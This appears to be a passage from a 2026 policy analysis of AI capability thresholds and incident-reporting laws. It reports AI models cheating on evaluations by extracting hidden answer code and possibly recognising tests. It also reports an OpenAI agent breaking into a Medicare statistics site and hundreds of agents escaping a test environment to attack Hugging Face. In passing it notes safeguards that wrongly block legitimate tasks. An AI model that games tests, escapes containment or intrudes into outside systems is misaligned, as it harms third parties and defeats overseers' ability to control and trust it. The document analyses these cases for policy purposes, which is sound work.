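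The trial may also understate the danger. It ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out the following February. Four in ten of the people with AI models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A real attacker might be unusually skilled or patient. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic, which supported the trial, calls the result ambiguous and points out that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

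### A score that depends on the scoring

Sometimes the tests produce a number that depends on a choice the testers make. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

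METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Suppose a safety framework required stricter safeguards at 40 hours.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The model crosses the hypothetical 40-hour trigger under two of the three scorings, but the intervals matter more. A "cannot rule out" rule would probably require the safeguards whichever scoring METR used, since even the lowest interval reaches 40 hours. A rule requiring strict proof would not require them under either of the first two scorings, because neither interval lies entirely above 40 hours. The third estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

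Neither extreme way of scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work the model can do. But for assessing what the model might do to achieve a goal, breaking into the test is also evidence of ability, though not the same ability as finishing a 270-hour project.

METR did not call any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not Critical in AI self-improvement, the danger category for models that speed up AI research. Its reasons were that other test scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Considering all the evidence was sensible, but a trend is a poor guide to sudden jumps, and thresholds are most needed for detecting those. OpenAI had supplied the other scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change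 its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly and that OpenAI noticed. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In September, OpenAI reported that in tests with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. The Japanese carriers' radio silence in 1941 also had two possible explanations.

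### Counting computation

Governments can avoid arguments about test scores by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

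A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. But the amount of computation is a weak guide to what the model can do. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability each year with a third of the previous year's computation. A model that first needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below both limits. A fixed limit also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as giving the model tools or more time to reason. It can miss a small model specialised in biology, and it covers large models that turn out to be harmless.

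Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, prefers "effective compute", which adjusts the count of computation for more efficient methods. She reports that OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. The adjustment is an estimate, so effective compute loses some of the certainty that made a simple count attractive. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, defines the most advanced AI by its capabilities. It sets no fixed limit on computation because what counts as most advanced changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions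 a model has.

These defects matter less if a developer who crosses the limit only has to run tests or file a report, because a needless test takes just some staff time. A ban on every model above 10^26 operations would block many harmless ones.

### Reporting before acting

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same distinction for capabilities. Her paper is about a hypothetical US government project to build highly advanced AI. She recommends that staff report capabilities at a level well below the one that would justify a pause. The dangers could begin during training, before any release, and abilities can appear suddenly. A low reporting level gives the people in charge time to order better tests before they have to decide whether to pause.

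*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" call for more protection and oversight as a model approaches them, and its "red lines" can trigger limits on the model's development or release. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models likewise provides for lighter tests at chosen points, such as a set increase in training computation. Legal duties to report incidents mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

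OpenAI's August 7 announcement worked as an early report, since outsiders learned of the possible danger 25 days before the company was sure of it. But the announcement was voluntary, and saying that a product may be dangerously capable is also good advertising. A government would also need the test results and a quick way to get them to senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

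### Thresholds that nobody can check

Early reporting only works if outsiders can tell when a developer has reached the reporting level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them, and most companies promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause.

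The absolute scores are debatable because one of the researchers had helped to propose the scheme that the criteria follow, and because the criteria measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

More precise wording would not solve everything, because METR would have had the same three answers even if the threshold had been exactly 40 hours. A framework also has to specify which test counts, how to score unexpected behaviour such as cheating, and what happens if the result is unclear. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 xAI was the only developer that had named the tests it would use, and it had not decided what scores would trigger a response.

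### The price of caution

A "cannot rule out" rule puts safeguards on some models that do not need them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may wrongly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if another company's software is using the model, the task stops. Only a small group of testers could use the full cybersecurity abilities at first. If an unneeded restriction keeps defenders from finding a flaw before attackers do, it causes some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

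A developer's claim that it cannot rule out a risk is also hard to disprove, though not impossible, since developers do sometimes clear a model. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity. In biology, however, such claims have become harder to disprove. Anthropic now says its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. In 2025 it said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4 if further study cleared the model, but it was still applying ASL-3 to new models in July 2026.

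Developers could answer the objection by announcing in advance what result would lead them to lift the safeguards. For the laboratory trial, that might be an interval entirely below a stated increase. Halving the uncertainty would require at least four times as many people, or about 600, and the models they used would again be out of date by the end. A developer might reasonably decide to keep a cheap filter rather than pay for such a trial. The same reasoning doesn't justify halting development indefinitely, which costs far more.

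### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause the development of more powerful models if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 version. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

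Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting the policy. Its tests had left models in a "zone of ambiguity", which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces some firm commitments with public goals. Anthropic promises to report on the risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

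The decision rule partly supports this change. A pause by one company is expensive and prevents less harm if a competitor releases an equally capable model a few weeks later, so it should require stronger evidence than a filter does. But if every developer's caution depends on its competitors, none of them has to pause, however strong the evidence. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

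A shorter pause needs less evidence to justify it. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, for example, lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest training run until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself when it had met them.

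## 2026: when AI developers must tell governments about incidents

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy. OpenAI identified the access in August but did not tell the government until September 10.

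Capability thresholds concern what a model might do, whereas incident reporting rules apply after something has happened. These rules must specify which events count, whom the developer must tell and how soon.

### Eighty-three days

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the access, counting both dates in Australian time. The access happened early on June 19, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The usual figure of 84 days combines the American date of the access with the Australian date of the email. For up to 54 of the 83 days, neither OpenAI nor the government noticed anything. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, and the company took at least another 29 days to send the email.

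It wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the website on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

Albanese criticised OpenAI for both the delay and the way it gave notice. He had a point, since the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the inbox it emailed existed for such reports, and the government then took more than a week to inform its own senior officials.

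A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of an incident could have shortened only the 29 days. The longer delay came from poor detection. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

### Suspicion or confidence

In October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He did not promise a time limit, and added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear "as soon as we know".

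Nine days earlier, his colleague Jason Kwon had told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI needs to be confident that an incident happened, but does not need to understand it fully. In August the company seems to have waited until it understood more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

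The decision rule favours telling the affected organisation early. Suppose a needless warning takes up five days of an agency's staff time, and an unrepaired weakness that somebody else exploits takes up the equivalent of 500. The warning is then worth sending if the chance that it is needed exceeds 5/(5 + 500), or about 1%. A partial warning would have been useful in August, because Services Australia confirmed the weakness five days after it received a short email, and a week before it first contacted OpenAI for details. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness in about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years in the past. Even if that is only roughly right, the weakness was dangerous whatever OpenAI's agent did, because other attackers could have exploited it while OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not.

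The best argument for waiting to report is the volume of material. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching 50 petabytes of records, with AI flagging items for people to examine. If it had passed on every flag, agencies would have received many mistaken warnings and might have stopped reading them. But the security team had already written up the Medicare case by August 12, so by then it was much more than an unreviewed flag.

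Transluce, an AI research laboratory, gave Canada early notice of attempted intrusions although it could not be certain who was responsible. It had found attempts on May 28 and June 9 to get into the systems of Canada's national library and archives, with tactics that matched earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI. It told the Canadian government on September 28 and published a statement two days later, according to TVN24's *Kolejny incydent. AI poza kontrolą*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said that nothing indicated a breach. Warning Canada while still uncertain seems to have done the country no harm, though a laboratory reporting on another company's agents has less to lose than the company does.

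### What Singapore and Australia want

Singapore reacted to the Australian case by asking the large AI companies for "full transparency immediately". CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* reports that K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, made the request in meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. He said the companies were cooperative but the talks were still "a work in progress". A week earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify them. OpenAI had the same choice when it decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

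Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that requiring developers to give the government access to their models could be counterproductive if it made them share less, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. That concern applies less to incident reporting. A developer can offer a government many kinds of access and withhold some, but if its agent has entered somebody's computer, the owner needs to know that one fact.

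Australia has chosen to legislate. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare incident, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It also announced six duties for developers of the most advanced models, including a duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The plan did not begin with the Medicare case, because *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described a proposed reporting duty on September 18, five days before Albanese revealed the breach.

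The announcement did not specify what counts as a notifiable incident or how quickly "rapidly" is, the details that matter most for a reporting threshold. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists both among the open questions. A parliamentary committee's final report then called for clear deadlines, but its recommendations do not change current law, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, so in early December 2026 Australia still had no binding deadline for reporting such an incident. Singapore had announced no such deadline when Lehane spoke in October.

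### Three definitions and their clocks

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to tell governments about incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Who receives the report | Time limit | What starts the clock |
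|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU, AI Act | A "serious incident" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
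| EU, code of practice | The same, with a separate limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the developer's model was involved |

California's definition covers four situations. Two require somebody to be hurt, and one of these is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth requires no harm, only that a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the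 police, within 24 hours.

New York's legislature had passed a broader definition of an incident in June 2025. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. The deadline in the table comes from her office's summary. The legislature's version also started the 72 hours when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, which left less time to investigate before the 72 hours began.

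Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. They must also report if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model caused the harm, so they cannot wait for proof. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, so they can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. This answers much of Lehane's concern about differing expectations.

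### The Medicare incident under the three rules

The Medicare incident was probably not reportable in California. Nobody was hurt, no catastrophic risk materialised, and although the agent got past the defences of an Australian website, nothing made public shows that it deceived OpenAI. The incident was probably not reportable under New York's amended definition either, and that law was not yet in force. The version the New York legislature first passed might have covered the incident, because the agent did something nobody had asked for, but OpenAI could still have argued that opening some statistical files was not evidence of an increased risk of mass harm.

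The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report. The code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and an agent's unauthorised entry into a government server arguably qualifies. But the agent disrupted nothing and apparently saw no personal data, so the breach may not have been serious enough. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an unreleased model that affected a country outside the EU.

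The table assumes that the incident did qualify and that OpenAI discovered it on August 12, the latest date consistent with the tabled documents.

| Rule | Reportable? | To whom | Deadline if it was | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | August 27 | 14 |
| New York (had it been in force) | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | August 15 | 26 |
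| EU code of practice | Arguable | AI Office | August 17 | 24 |

Reports filed by these deadlines would have come too late to stop the access, and would have gone to an office in California, New York or Brussels. None of the three rules would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. California's 24-hour rule could in principle lead to a report to a foreign authority, but only when somebody's life or health is in imminent danger. These laws are meant to inform the regulators who supervise the developer. A separate duty to warn the organisation whose computer the agent entered, with a lower threshold, would have been more useful in this incident.

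The clocks also share a weakness with the treaty rule for outbreaks, whose 24 hours begin only after a government has assessed the event. If a developer never searches its records, it discovers no incidents and its clock doesn't start. OpenAI's review, which Kwon said would go back to November 2025, is to the company's credit, but no clock in the table would have required it. The EU code partly closes this gap by calling on developers to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and user complaints.

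### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI carried out that review because of a more serious incident. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public that month. Its report and an independent one by METR appeared on August 26.

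The attack became public in five days, mostly because the victim noticed it. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Activity on that scale is much easier to spot than one agent reading a few files on a statistics server.

The case for having to report this incident is stronger than for the Medicare one. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, OpenAI had until July 25 to tell the AI Office. In California, the duty to report would depend on the provision about deception. The agents did escape OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, but somebody would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.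 METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, which a lawyer could use to argue for or against reporting. If the incident met California's definition, the deadline was August 4. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot simply look up whether a company has filed one.

There had been earlier signs. The attempts on the Canadian archives, which may have been OpenAI's, came in May and June, and the Medicare access came in June. OpenAI did not treat the Medicare access as a warning because it did not know about it. Its own records contained the evidence, but it searched them only after the attack on Hugging Face.

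One warning sign was public before the July incident. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol described the model's frequent cheating, including one test in which it extracted hidden code. If METR is right about their motive, the agents in July had a similar goal and went much further to achieve it. But the connection looks closer in hindsight than it was. Models often cheat on tests, and very few had been known to attack a real company, so the likelihood ratio of cheating as a sign of such an attack was probably modest. It may have justified searching recent records for agents that had left their test environments, which takes little effort, but not halting the tests.

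OpenAI's competitors had relevant evidence too. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026) reports that Meta and Google made similar admissions. If one developer had identified such a breach in the spring and told the others, they would all have had reason to check their own test environments before July. No rule required developers to tell each other, and the disclosures do not show when each company first knew of its breaches.

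Since then OpenAI has treated incidents more like warnings. Besides the review and the training pause, on September 16 it published six more reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company still chooses which incidents to include.

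### The case for a narrow definition

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues that a reporting duty should be narrow because the few reports that matter are hard to find among the rest if developers must report too much. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, avoids that problem.

The number of reports could be large. OpenAI said its review covered billions of agent runs. Suppose a developer carries out one billion runs a year, and in one of every 100,000 the agent tries something outside its instructions. A rule that covered every such attempt would produce 10,000 reports a year. Ten officials examining three reports a day each would get through about 6,900. If only ten of the 10,000 reports involved an agent actually getting into somebody else's computer, the officials could expect to miss three of them.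 A rule limited to actual entries would produce ten reports, and the officials could spend weeks on each.

Experience with medicines supports both sides. The European Medicines Agency's statistical screening shows that regulators can find warning signals in a large volume of reports. But the EU dropped one of drug companies' reporting duties because that duty had produced so little.

SB 53 goes too far in the other direction. Three of its four situations require actual harm, and two of those require a death or an injury, so the state learns of most dangers only after someone has been harmed. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These fill part of the gap, but a summary is a poor substitute for a report of a specific event because the developer decides what was important.

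Governments could solve the volume problem fairly simply by asking for less information about less serious events. A developer could report each entry into an outside system within days, list attempted entries once a month in a standard form, and give only a yearly count of agents that broke a rule inside a test. If OpenAI had detected the Canadian attempts, they would then have appeared in a list in June or July.

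### Near misses and the aviation model

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Medicare incident was close to one. If the agent had found a similar weakness in a system holding patient records, it would have exposed real people's health details. It was mostly luck that this did not happen. Albanese said an incident could have "more serious implications" elsewhere.

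Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they allow people to fix a fault before it kills anyone. The aviation industry learned this after TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington on December 1, 1974, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

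The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA may not use them to penalise the person who filed them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has typically received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

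Both Australian inquiries suggest something similar for AI. The rapid review's fourth recommendation is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections like Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyberattack. The parliamentary committee would stop regulators from using the information in a developer's incident report to impose penalties, although regulators could still investigate independently. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, counted the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

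The aviation model will only partly work for AI. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a description of an incident may be enough to identify the company. Developers also compete on their reputation for safety, and a rival could use a candid report against them. The NASA system was designed for individuals, so its nearest equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel for a developer's employees. They may need one, since former employees told the British committee about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. For companies, the closer parallel is a separate FAA programme in which an airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses its own violation and corrects it.

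Protecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them either. The Dallas Morning News found in March 2019 that American pilots had used the NASA system to complain about the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash in 2018. They complained about its manual and about unexpected nose-down movements, though those movements may have had a different cause from the crashes. Nobody seems to have re-examined the FAA's assumption about how pilots would respond because of these complaints.

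Protecting companies that report incidents also conflicts with punishing them, and Australia is considering both. The rapid review's eighth recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to work. But executives who could be prosecuted over an incident have a strong reason not to look for one, and to be slow to conclude that one has occurred. The compromise in aviation is to protect the report but still allow crimes to be punished using other evidence. For AI, that evidence will usually be in the developer's records, so a regulator would need the power to inspect them. It could also penalise late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. OpenAI faces no penalty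 for either in the Medicare case. The Australian Federal Police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.
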